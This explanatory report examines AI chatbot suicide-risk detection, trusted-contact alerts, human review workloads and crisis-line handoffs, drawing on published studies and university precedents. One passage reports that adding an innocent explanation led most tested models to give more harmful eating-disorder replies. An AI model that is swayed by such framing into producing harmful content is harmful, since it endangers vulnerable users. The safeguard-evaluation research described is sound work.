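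The French patients had far more contact with psychiatric services than most ChatGPT users, and a directive takes much longer to write than a name and an email address. Even so, the gap between 7% and 55% suggests that few people will enrol after reading a page of instructions, but more might after talking to someone they trust. A therapist or doctor could suggest Trusted Contact to a patient and help them choose someone. *Advance decision-making in mental health* reports uptake in research projects of around 30% to 50% of those eligible, so many people decline or never finish even with encouragement.

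A completed document may also go unused. Of the 107 people in the French peer-support group who wrote a directive, 29 used it in a crisis during the following year. Some of the other 78 will have had no crisis, so non-use does not always mean the directive failed.

Legislators have had to decide whether a person can cancel the plan during the crisis it was meant for. In 2006, a Californian could revoke a directive by telling a health care provider, but someone in Illinois first had to be found competent. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes a stricter kind, in which patients consent in advance to involuntary treatment and cannot withdraw that consent in the circumstances for which they gave it. The Netherlands has explicit legal rules for these directives.

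Trusted Contact follows the looser Californian model, because users can remove their contact at any time. A binding version would keep the contact in place when someone changes their mind in a crisis. But a member of the treatment team signs a self-binding directive along with the patient, and OpenAI has no comparable clinician who knows the user. A binding version would also stop people from leaving if a partner had pressured them to enrol. For a consumer product, the freedom to withdraw seems right, even though some people will withdraw when they most need help.

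Mental health law in England and Wales will replace the "nearest relative" with a "nominated person", whom the patient can choose, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Health bodies will also have to tell patients that they can record their care preferences in advance choice documents.

### Emergency contacts at British universities

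The closest precedent comes from the University of Bristol. Ben Murray, a 19-year-old student there, died in May 2018 while the university was dismissing him through a process with no face-to-face meetings. His father campaigned for universities to be able to contact families when they were worried about a student. BBC News' *Ben Murray* dates the resulting scheme to September 2018, but *Suicide-safer universities* (2022), a guide from Universities UK, which represents British universities, gives 2017.

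Every Bristol student has to name a contact at registration and again each year. The university will call that person without the student's consent in a matter of life or death. Students can choose whether to let it also call in less extreme cases, when staff have serious concerns about their wellbeing.

Most students at one British university agreed to let it notify their emergency contacts in a mental health emergency. *Notifying university students' emergency contacts in mental health emergencies* (2023) analysed the university's records and found opt-in rates of 91.2% among 29,799 students in 2020 and 90.4% among 31,998 in 2021.

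In 2020, students with probable clinical depression had 37% lower odds of opting in than other students, after the researchers accounted for characteristics such as age and gender. Because nearly everyone opted in, the gap in percentage points was much smaller. If 91% of students without depression opted in, about 86% of students with depression did. This gives Lockman's concern some support, but most of the vulnerable students still agreed when the university asked everyone.

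Despite the high opt-in rate, many students seem to have ticked a box during registration and thought no more about it. *Barriers to students opting-in to universities notifying emergency contacts* (Linton, Biddle and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of Bristol students, answered by 2,637 people, about a tenth of the student body. More than half (54%) were unsure what they had chosen some months earlier, and only 58% of those who remembered recalled opting in. The respondents may not have been typical.

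The 320 students who explained why they had not opted in most often said they did not want their contact to worry. Others preferred to tell the person themselves or to deal with the problem alone. Some expected a call to do harm. One student's parents had threatened to take them out of university if they did not seem happy enough, and another had named their scholarship provider as their contact and feared losing the money. Several students who had not opted in still said they would understand a call if they were suicidal. ChatGPT's focus on suicide may therefore be easier to accept than a university's broader criterion of "serious concerns".

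ChatGPT users currently have to find the feature in their settings. OpenAI could probably raise enrolment by asking every adult user directly, as Bristol does, and letting them decline. More people would probably then enrol without thinking, but ChatGPT's design would limit the harm. The contact has to accept, whereas universities generally leave it to the student to tell the person, and the warning reminds the user of the arrangement before anyone acts on it. OpenAI could also ask users to update their contact every year, as Universities UK advises universities to do with students, since the right person may change.

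Bristol rarely uses the permission. It called contacts 36 times in the scheme's first year and 98 times in 2021–22, or about three calls for every 1,000 students. Alison Golden, the university's director of student health and inclusion, told BBC News that staff call when they are struggling to get a student to engage with support. She said it was too complicated to claim that the scheme alone would save lives.

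Universities can also find out more before they call. At Bristol, a small group of senior staff decides whether to call. At York, at least two staff members discuss the student's recent behaviour, any medical history they know of and whether sharing information might increase the risk, according to the University of York's *Trusted Contact*. York students must name an emergency contact, and they may also name a trusted contact whom the university can call before a situation becomes an emergency. The two can be different people, so there is already a precedent for letting ChatGPT users name more than one contact.

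Like OpenAI, universities try to tell the person before they call a trusted contact. The University of Dundee does this unless the student cannot give informed consent, staff cannot reach the student, or the delay would be unreasonable. A university needs those exceptions because a student may have disappeared. OpenAI can apply a stricter rule because ChatGPT can show its warning in the conversation that prompted it.

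The follow-up after the call differs more. Universities UK encourages universities to offer continuing support to families and friends, and the University of the West of England has a liaison role that gives them a consistent point of contact during a crisis, so a parent frightened by the first call has someone to ring back.

Around 30 universities had opt-in schemes by 2022, but Universities UK did not go as far as recommending them. It thought there were other ways to involve families earlier, and it cautioned that there might be risks around students who did not opt in. Universities can still contact someone in an emergency without the student's permission because they already hold a name and number, but OpenAI has no such details for an adult who never named a contact.

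The two systems also leave a gap. Trusted Contact is unavailable in ChatGPT Edu, the version that OpenAI sells to universities. A student who has named a contact with both OpenAI and the university could write about suicide in a university-provided ChatGPT account without OpenAI notifying a contact. The university wouldn't call one either unless someone on its staff learned of it.

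## Detecting risk and reviewing it before anyone is told

Once a parent or trusted contact has enrolled, the company has to work out, from text alone, which conversations that person should be told about. OpenAI and Meta both flag conversations for human review using classifiers, which are software that sorts text into categories.

Reviewers see only what the classifier flags. They can stop a false alarm, but they cannot recover a case that the classifier missed.

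### What each stage can get wrong

People in danger often don't say so plainly. A classifier that looks for explicit statements will miss someone who writes that they are tired of everything, or that their family will soon have one less worry. Fiction causes false alarms when a novelist's suicidal character sounds like a real person, and missed cases when a real person attributes their own thoughts to a character.

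Risk is hard to detect in long conversations because the meaning of a message can depend on something the user wrote a hundred messages earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI listed long conversations among the situations where ChatGPT's safeguards needed strengthening. Detection is also hard in other languages, whose idioms and abbreviations may be rare in a classifier's training data.

With Trusted Contact, OpenAI warns the user before an employee reviews the flag, so the review can't prevent a false alarm from reaching the user. The novelist may read that OpenAI could soon contact a friend, even if a reviewer dismisses the flag ten minutes later.

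The reviewer has more context than the classifier but still only has text. An unsure crisis counsellor would ask the caller a question, but the process OpenAI describes has no step for the reviewer to speak to the user. A reviewer can also judge the danger correctly and still decide poorly about the notice, for instance because the user is already on the phone to a friend.

### Earlier systems at Facebook and in schools

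Facebook built a similar process before chatbots became popular. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) describes how the company used AI to prioritize reported posts, videos and live streams for its reviewers. Reviewers could see where in a video viewers had commented or reacted most. Facebook also automated looking up contact details for local emergency services.

Jokes and exaggeration were a problem from the start. Facebook (2018) gives the example "I have so much homework I want to kill myself". Its engineers had few posts that expressed real suicidal thoughts and vastly more that did not, so the classifier had trouble learning the difference. They made progress by using posts that users had reported as suicidal but trained reviewers had judged harmless, which were much more useful for training it than ordinary posts.

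OpenAI and Meta could use their own reviewers' decisions in the same way, since every dismissed flag is a possible training example. But if reviewers wrongly dismiss a certain kind of conversation, the classifier will learn not to flag it, and reviewers will then stop seeing the cases that might have led them to correct the mistake.

According to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI*, the strongest signals came from friends and family, who reported worrying posts and commented on them. Chatbot companies lack these signals because nobody else is present in the conversation. But people may tell a chatbot far more than they would post, as Sophie Rottenberg did. Facebook also used training data from some languages to improve detection in others for which it had little or none. It acknowledged that the classifier missed some posts that expressed suicidal thoughts.

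Schools also use monitoring software such as Gaggle, which scans what pupils write in their school accounts and alerts staff to possible danger. False alarms are likely because those accounts contain essays on *Romeo and Juliet* and stories for English lessons. But a teacher who knows the pupil can often recognise a homework assignment at once, or take the pupil aside the same day.

### How well software recognises risk

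Neither OpenAI nor Meta gave the sensitivity or specificity of its classifier when it announced its alerts. The closest published evidence comes from Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI.

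Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot can offer crisis resources such as the 988 helpline, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can display a banner with similar information. The classifier uses a fast model to flag messages that might be relevant, then a slower language model to remove false alarms.

To find out what the classifier missed, the researchers had another language model, the "judge", read each conversation four times. Clinicians then read the conversations that only the judge had flagged and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them. In 77 of those, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway.

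That is a good result for a product that shows people a helpline number, but it would be a worse one for third-party escalation. A company that relied on this classifier to trigger alerts would have told nobody about the 80. The classifier and the judge both flagged 456 conversations. Even if all of these were real cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the cases that the judge helped to find.

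The researchers also gave clinicians 600 randomly chosen conversations without showing them the software's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. Its specificity was therefore 99.2%, and 55% of its flags were correct. But with only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

Ash's users also discuss suicide and self-harm unusually often, in about 1% of conversations. If the rate were 0.15% and the judge performed equally well, only 15% of its flags would be correct.

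One user in the study had explained a private set of symbols and colours that stood for self-harm and degrees of danger. When the user later wrote only in those symbols, the classifier did not react, but the chatbot, which had the earlier explanation, recognised their meaning and offered help. A classifier that reads messages without that history will miss private codes, and possibly family nicknames and running jokes.

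Clinicians agreed more often about what these conversations showed than about how to respond to them. Two psychologists reached the same conclusion in 97% of 343 cases. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. A company's reviewers have to make both kinds of judgement, first deciding what the conversation shows and then whether it justifies a notice.

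#### When the signs come one at a time

In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (November 2026), Peart, Hafner and Rocher tested what happens when a user reveals distress gradually. With three mental health support workers in London, they wrote nine scenarios covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of seriousness. In each scenario, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the kitchen, and mentions five worrying things in passing. In the depression scenarios, these are withdrawal from other people, poor concentration, loss of appetite, low motivation and bad sleep.

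In half of the test conversations, the user gave all five signs in the 21st message, and in the other half the user gave one sign in every fifth message. The user's words were the same in both, apart from light editing to make the combined message read naturally. The effect remained when the researchers repeated the test without that editing. Two of the support workers had decided in advance how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the person's safety. They thought the response should be nearly the same whether the signs came together or separately.

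The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations on six models, including controls with no worrying signs. Another language model graded the reply to the 21st message in each conversation, and its grades closely matched those of a researcher who checked 80 of them.

| Model | Met the support workers' standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
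|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |

Every model did worse when the signs were scattered, but the drop was far smaller for the two Claude models. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered signs, but met the support workers' demanding standard in only 3%, usually because it did not respond firmly enough. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of them.

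These figures describe the chatbots' replies and do not show how often an alert system would fail, because the researchers tested the models without the classifiers, memory and instructions that companies add to their products. Five remarks about sleep and appetite may not justify alerting a relative anyway. But an alert classifier that judges each message separately would have the same weakness, and a reviewer who reads only the latest message would see a request for help with a recipe.

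Peart and colleagues also warn of the opposite error. A model that becomes better at connecting scattered signs may start to treat the mention of a single late night as a cause for concern. They recommend that future tests include mild remarks that do not indicate risk, even taken together.

#### Hints, long conversations and other languages

Other tests had similar results. In a study by Li and colleagues (2025), cited by Peart and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. Wei and colleagues simulated conversations in which recognising the danger required some cultural knowledge. GPT-5 referred to the risk in only 41.7% of its responses, but the older GPT-4o did so in just 8.3%, so newer models may be better at this. Kalinich and colleagues inserted suicidal statements at different points in transcripts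 of real therapy, up to 200 turns in, and found that models flagged them less reliably the later they came.

*SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested models on Chinese group chats and varied how much of each chat they could see. With only the first 30%, the models recognised most harmless chats, but they recognised suicide attempts poorly until they had seen most of the conversation. Chatbot conversations may unfold differently because they don't include messages from other people. If the same pattern holds, though, a classifier that assesses a conversation early will identify harmless conversations more reliably than suicide attempts.

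An innocent explanation can also mislead a model. When Stamatis and colleagues added one to requests for harmful material about eating disorders, six of the seven models they tested gave more harmful replies. Some people who give such explanations are telling the truth, so a classifier cannot simply ignore them.

Researchers can make tests harder by simulating users. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used simulated people with four levels of risk, some of whom spoke openly while others were vague. The testers knew each person's level of risk in advance, whereas clinicians reviewing real conversations have to infer it. However, Stamatis and colleagues argue that simulated users tend to be too agreeable and do not talk as real people do.

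In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said earlier, to help ChatGPT deal with danger that emerges slowly. A model writes them, and ChatGPT consults them for a limited time if a serious concern arises, even in a separate conversation. In OpenAI's own tests, the rate of safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. OpenAI did not give the starting level, so the rate might have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes.

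OpenAI presents the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's answers and does not say whether it also uses them for alerts. The summaries could help a reviewer who would otherwise see only one ambiguous conversation, but they could also mislead the reviewer if they attributed a fictional character's words to the user.

### What review would take at 12 million users

Small differences in specificity matter a lot at the scale of a consumer chatbot. Suppose that 12 million users have enrolled in an alert system and that 0.15% of them, or 18,000, have a conversation showing real risk in a given week. A classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 14,400 of these users and misses 3,600. The table compares two versions of this classifier, assuming one flag per user and ten minutes per review.

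| In one week | Specificity of 99.9% | Specificity of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 14,400 | 14,400 |
| False flags | about 12,000 | about 120,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 11% |
| Hours of review | about 4,400 | about 22,400 |
| Full-time staff, at 40 hours each | about 110 | about 560 |

The two classifiers differ by less than one percentage point, but the worse one would require five times as many reviewers. To review flags within an hour, the company would need people on duty at all times. If the work were spread evenly over the week, it would occupy 26 reviewers at any moment with the better classifier and 133 with the other, before allowing for breaks, training or busy periods such as Sunday night.

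OpenAI describes the reviewers for Trusted Contact as a small team. If this is accurate, probably either far fewer than 12 million people have enrolled, the classifier flags only a small fraction of conversations like these, or the reviewers spend much less than ten minutes on each flagged conversation. A very selective classifier would keep the workload down but miss more people at risk.

Good reviewers would make the notices much more accurate than the flags. Suppose they dismissed 90% of the false flags and 5% of the real cases. They would then send about 14,900 notices with the better classifier, 92% of them right, and about 25,700 with the other, 53% of them right. With either classifier, the system would miss 24% of the people at risk, most because the classifier didn't flag them and the rest because reviewers dismissed the flag.

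These rates are invented, and real reviewers might do worse when nine out of ten flags are false, because someone who has dismissed forty conversations in a shift may be quicker to dismiss the next one.

### Why predicting suicide is much harder

In this example, a "real case" is a conversation that shows risk, not a person who will go on to attempt suicide. Suicide attempts are much rarer and far harder to predict.

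Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, put the risk of suicide in the general population at about 0.01% a year. At that rate, 1,200 of the 12 million users would die by suicide in a year, or about 23 in a week. Even if all 23 had shown their distress to the chatbot that week, only about one in 780 real cases would involve someone who died that week. The other 779 may still badly need help. Neither the company nor the recipient could tell which of the 780 would otherwise have died.

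*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that the factors they examined predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Prediction had not improved over that time. The studies had rarely considered many factors together, so the review recommended a move to machine learning.

*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) examined 64 statistical models, based on data from more than 14 million people. Most of the models classified people well overall, but when they flagged someone as likely to die by suicide, they were right 1% of the time or less.

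Spittal and colleagues later reviewed 53 studies of machine learning, most of which used health records. In studies that followed groups of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of those who later died by suicide or were treated in hospital for self-harm. In studies of suicide, about 6% of the patients marked as high risk died by suicide, and in studies of self-harm, about 17% of those marked as high risk were treated in hospital. If an algorithm of similar quality were used on the general population, roughly one in 1,000 of the people it marked as high risk would die by suicide. The reviewers concluded that machine learning did no better than older questionnaires, though only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias.

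*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports more hopeful results, with five models performing well on new groups of patients. However, researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models this way, and nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias.

The two 2025 reviews disagree partly because they emphasise different measures. Seyedsalehi and colleagues look at how well a model ranks people, meaning whether those who later harm themselves tend to score higher than those who do not. A model can rank people well and still be wrong about most of the people it ranks highest. Ranking may help a busy clinic decide whom to see first, but it gives a parent much less information about whether their own child is in danger.

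Clinicians also struggle to predict self-harm. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a review of patients leaving hospital. Clinicians had judged that 70% of the patients who later injured themselves were not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they considered high risk did not injure themselves. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the final contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Human reviewers can establish that a conversation is about a character in a novel, but they cannot reliably predict who will die by suicide.

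#### Why "soon" is harder than "eventually"

Teismann and colleagues explain why it is harder to predict what a person will do tonight than what they will do over the next year. Fewer people die in a day than in a year, but an assessment marks the same number as high risk for either period, so a larger share of its warnings will be wrong over the shorter one.

They illustrate this with patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. Using sensitivity and specificity from an earlier review, they calculate about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of suicide over a year, about 220 over a month and roughly 4,600 over a single day. These figures are modelled, and the one-day estimate is rough, but the ratio rises over shorter periods because fewer suicides occur in them.

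The imminent-risk threshold for referrals therefore covers the period in which prediction is weakest. A reviewer can still judge the present conversation and respond if, for example, the person says they have a plan and intend to act tonight, even though nobody can say how likely they are to carry it out.

Teismann and colleagues defend acting on such judgements. They draw on what the psychologist Joseph Obegi calls the precautionary principle. It allows a clinician to act when harm is plausible and serious but can't be quantified, because doing nothing would be unacceptable. Doctors treat chest pain this way, without first predicting a heart attack. OpenAI's sample notice to a trusted contact fits this approach because it reports that the person discussed suicide, without predicting what they will do.

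### Where to set the threshold

A company can set any classifier to flag weaker signs of risk, which catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. In the example with 12 million users, suppose that a lower threshold increased sensitivity from 80% to 90% and reduced specificity from 99.9% to 99%. Each week, the company would find 1,800 more of the people at risk, but it would also flag about 108,000 more people who were not at risk, or 60 for every additional real case.

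Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those 60 users. If reviewers dismiss the flags and the users never hear of them, the users lose some privacy and the company loses ten hours of staff time. If the users are all warned that a friend may be told, as Trusted Contact users are, some may stop writing honestly. If their parents receive alerts, 60 families will be frightened.

Ash's developers had to make this choice because of the review workload. In September 2025, they sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings, unless the classifier had already caught it. The clinicians read 276 conversations and confirmed a risk in 45 (16%), but they couldn't keep up with the false alarms. In December, the developers therefore required three flags out of four. The clinicians then had only 68 conversations to read and confirmed a risk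 in 35 (51%).

The researchers checked what the stricter rule would have missed in September. Among the 318 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice, they found none in which a person at risk went without crisis resources. That is reassuring for Ash, but the same check would not be enough for an alert system, because it would count a case as a success if the person saw a helpline number but did not call it and nobody else learned of the danger.

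The company sets the threshold, but other people bear the errors. If the system misses someone at risk, the user and their family suffer the consequences. If it raises a false alarm, the user loses privacy and the person notified is frightened. Because the company pays the reviewers, it has a reason to flag fewer conversations. Once a reviewer is reading one, though, the company has a reason to notify more readily, because a missed death may lead to a lawsuit like the Raine family's, while a needless message to a parent probably does the company little harm. Meta's policy of alerting parents when a teenager's meaning is unclear may be right, but it is also the safer policy for Meta.

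In NPR's *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the law professor Ryan Calo asked whether monitoring would be justified if it gave a reliable answer, intervening was unlikely to cause further harm, and the danger was important enough to prevent. Suicide meets the last condition. Whether a system meets the others depends on what the company does after flagging a conversation, so a single threshold for every response makes little sense. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it, such as a novelist, does almost no harm, and the software can do it on weak evidence without review. Reading a private conversation needs more justification, telling a parent or friend needs more still, and sending police needs the most.

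The company could also let adult users decide. Peart and colleagues suggest a mode that looks for signs of distress across conversations, which people would turn on after learning what it stores. Trusted Contact could similarly let users choose whether it sends a notice at the first serious sign or only when the user seems to be in immediate danger. Someone who has survived a suicide attempt may want the earlier notice, while a crime writer might enrol only if the later one were available.

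## Passing a user to a crisis line or clinician

A chatbot can show a helpline number on weak evidence of risk, but the number helps only if the user contacts the line and somebody answers. A company can leave the user to make that connection alone or handle part of it.

### From a number on the screen to a clinician in the chat

| Form of handoff | What the user must do | What information moves | Where people drop out |
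|---|---|---|---|
| A number on the screen | Leave the chat, call and explain everything | Nothing from the chat | Before calling, or while waiting for an answer |
| A button that starts a call or text | Tap it, then explain everything | Nothing from the chat | Before tapping, or when they have to find the first words |
| A drafted message | Read the draft, change it and send it | Only what the user sends | Before sending, or while waiting for a reply |
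| A direct connection with a summary | Agree to the transfer and the summary | An account of the conversation, perhaps with a location | When the chatbot asks for consent, or if no counsellor is free |
| A clinician employed by the service | Keep writing after the clinician joins | Possibly the whole conversation | On learning that a person is joining |

A drafted message is still a cold handoff, but it helps people who do not know how to begin and lets them see exactly what the counsellor will read.

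A summary of the chat would spare a user who has been typing for two hours from explaining everything again. It could also mislead the counsellor, because models make mistakes when they summarise. A counsellor who wrongly reads that the user has a suicide plan may start with the wrong questions. The company could reduce this risk by letting the user correct the summary before sending it.

The main chatbots use the simpler forms of handoff. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that users can reach through one-click messages. OpenAI set this up with ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of helplines. According to eMHIC's *Localized Crisis Helplines Integrated into ChatGPT and Sora*, OpenAI does not monitor the conversation between the user and the counsellor, and the counsellor cannot see the user's OpenAI account.

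Anthropic also worked with ThroughLine on the crisis support in its chatbot, Claude. Users in the United States can call or text 988, and those elsewhere get a directory. Anthropic does not pass on the conversation or any account details. It also offers a safety plan, which is a short list of steps to take and people to contact in a crisis, made in advance.

These arrangements protect privacy well, but a user who has told the chatbot everything has to tell it all again.

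In October 2024, Character.AI announced a pop-up that directs users to the national lifeline when they type certain phrases about suicide or self-harm.

ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises verified helplines in 178 countries. Helplines need checking because their services change. In July 2025, for example, the US government ended the 988 line's "press 3" option, which connected young LGBTQ+ callers to specially trained counsellors (AJMC, 2026). A model trained on older text could still recommend that option. ThroughLine also sells "AI conversational guidance", so some people may deal with a second piece of software before they reach a counsellor.

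None of these arrangements brings a human into the same chat. *Characteristics of Youth Crisis App Users* (Westlund Schreiner, Farstead and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeUT, an app available to nearly all young people in Utah. SafeUT needs no transfer because licensed clinicians answer its users by phone or text at any hour.

The network of licensed therapists that OpenAI has suggested would be hard to staff at ChatGPT's size. Each week, 1.5 million people may show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Talking to each of them for 20 minutes would take 500,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 12,500 clinicians.

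Sending those users to existing lines adds to the lines' workload. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits American federal programmes, counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats to 988 between July 2022 and September 2025, or roughly 113,000 a week. If one in ten of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users contacted a line, helplines around the world would receive 150,000 more contacts a week. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* notes that relatively few American states have adopted the telecom fees that could fund their call centres. An AI company that sends people to helplines therefore has a good reason to help pay for them.

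### Why people do not use the number

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, during a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person got frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep.

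The researchers do not say how many of the 53 people received a referral. Even if all of them did, and the true rate of calling were 3%, a group this small would have no callers about one time in five. Only four were actively suicidal. The others wrote about problems such as a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or worsening depression, and some may have thought a crisis line was not meant for them.

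Their reasons for choosing a chatbot suggest that many needed more than a phone number. A third feared that people would judge them, and about a quarter did not want to be a burden. Another third had no professional or friend available at the time. More than half had never tried a helpline.

Still, 60% took what the researchers call a positive action after the conversation. They used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested (22%), sought professional care (20%) or talked to a friend or relative (18%). The study cannot show that the chatbot caused these actions. The researchers recruited people through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, and asked about their most memorable experience. Most were satisfied with the chatbot, and people with worse experiences may have been less likely to take part.

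Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians, advocates and other mental health experts, who stressed the value of human contact. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should make the user more ready to take a positive step and reduce the risk of a harmful one. They propose "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say. One interviewee suggested that the chatbot could ask whether the user has a person or place to go to the next day.

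A bridge conversation suits the reasons people gave better than repeating a number does. Someone who is afraid of being a burden may find it easier to contact a sister after rehearsing the first two sentences. But the study didn't test such a conversation, and a chatbot that is good at it might replace the sister. The researchers recognise this risk, and that a bridge conversation may be unsuitable when someone needs immediate help. The helpline button should therefore stay on the screen throughout.

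Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, says one difficulty companies still face is handing off users who do not want to be handed off.

The wording of a referral can also discourage people from seeking help. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, showed chatbot replies to 19 practitioners who work with young people. One said that a child who did not realise a relationship was abusive would never call a line with "national sexual assault" in its name. The same practitioner thought that describing school staff as mandated reporters, though accurate, would probably scare a child out of asking for help. It was not always clear whether the practitioners wanted chatbots to omit such information or phrase it more gently. Omitting it might get more children to talk, but a child who then learned that the teacher had to file a report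 could feel tricked.

The practitioners also found many replies too long, and one wanted the list to start with the person best placed to help, such as a school counsellor. They judged single replies to invented messages, so their comments are little evidence of how longer conversations would go.

### Trials of a different kind of referral

The Koko app lets anonymous users post about their troubles and get replies from other users. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a test of a short automated exercise for people who doubted that a crisis service was for them.

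Koko's software and moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services. About half, chosen at random, then used the app as usual. Koko asked the others how likely they were to use the services, and only 22% said "very likely". The rest could open a menu of common concerns and read a brief answer to each. The most common concerns were just wanting to chat (53%), not wanting the police called (43%) and finding their thoughts too intense (31%). In the answer about the police, users were told that lifelines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

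Five hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. Among the 652 people who replied, 48.9% of those offered the exercise said yes, compared with 39.8% of the others. If none of the people who did not reply had tried a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%. Koko would therefore have to offer the exercise to 11 to 23 people for one more to try a service.

The trial has a large sample and random assignment, but its main result is self-reported. Among people who had told Koko they were not in crisis at all, 41% later reported using a crisis service. The researchers suggest that some of these people had hidden a real crisis. Others may have answered yes after only opening a link. Morris is also a co-founder of Koko.

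It is also unclear which part of the exercise worked. People who read about more of their worries were no more likely to use a service, so the question about their intentions may explain some of the effect. In both groups, more than three times as many people reported using a text line as reported using a suicide hotline. A chatbot that offers only a phone call may therefore fail to connect people who would have been willing to text.

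Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried a similar exercise on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. They recruited 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts but little interest in contacting the line. They asked all of them to choose a reason for their reluctance, and the most common was that their problems were not serious enough. Half then read a message tailored to the reason they had chosen, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. The other half read general advice.

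The tailored message did not lead more people to click through to the helpline. Among the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those who read it clicked, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who read the tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, at 2.78 out of 5 compared with 2.55. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not find out whether they did.

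The Dutch result is a reason for caution about Koko's, but the trials differ. The Dutch trial measured immediate clicks, while Koko asked users about the next several hours. The Dutch comparison group also had to give a reason for its reluctance, while Koko's was asked nothing. If being asked is what helps, both Dutch groups would have been helped and the trial would have found no difference between them.

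A third of the Dutch participants clicked through, regardless of which text they read, whereas fewer than 10% of people who take the site's ordinary self-test go on to the contact page. Study volunteers may be more willing to seek help. But the trial also ended with a choice between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline", which may have mattered more than the text above them. Chatbot companies could test this by comparing a helpline number at the end of a paragraph with a similar pair of buttons.

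### What people gain from a crisis line

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) interviewed 437 suicidal adults about 13 days after they had called one of 12 crisis centres in 2020 or 2021. More than half had attempted suicide before. Nearly all (97.7%) said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had done at least a little to stop them from killing themselves. But 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again since the call.

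The study had no comparison group of similar people who did not call, so it cannot show how many callers would have got through the crisis without calling. The counsellors invited callers to take part and may have chosen those whose calls had gone well. They did not invite anyone who needed emergency services. The results therefore show what willing callers thought of the service, which is useful but weaker evidence than the 88% figure makes it appear.

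About two-thirds of the callers had made a plan with the counsellor for any future crisis. Of these, 77% said the call had helped a lot, compared with 59% of callers without a plan. But callers with a plan were not significantly less likely to have suicidal thoughts again. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) cites the finding about helpfulness as support for safety planning. The plan itself may not be the cause, though, because good counsellors may be better both at making plans and at helping people.

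Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened, solved problems with them and attended to their safety had fewer recurring suicidal thoughts. A referral to mental health services made no significant difference to any outcome. This gives chatbot companies a reason to care about who answers, and not to count every referral as a success.

The results for text and chat are less positive, although chatbot users might find these services the most natural. In earlier studies that Gould and colleagues summarise, two-thirds of suicidal people who used the Lifeline's chat service found it helpful, as did nearly 90% of people who texted Crisis Text Line. About half of the suicidal users of each service felt less suicidal by the end. Those studies used automated surveys instead of interviews, and people may be more polite to an interviewer, so the gap between phone and text could be smaller than it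 looks.

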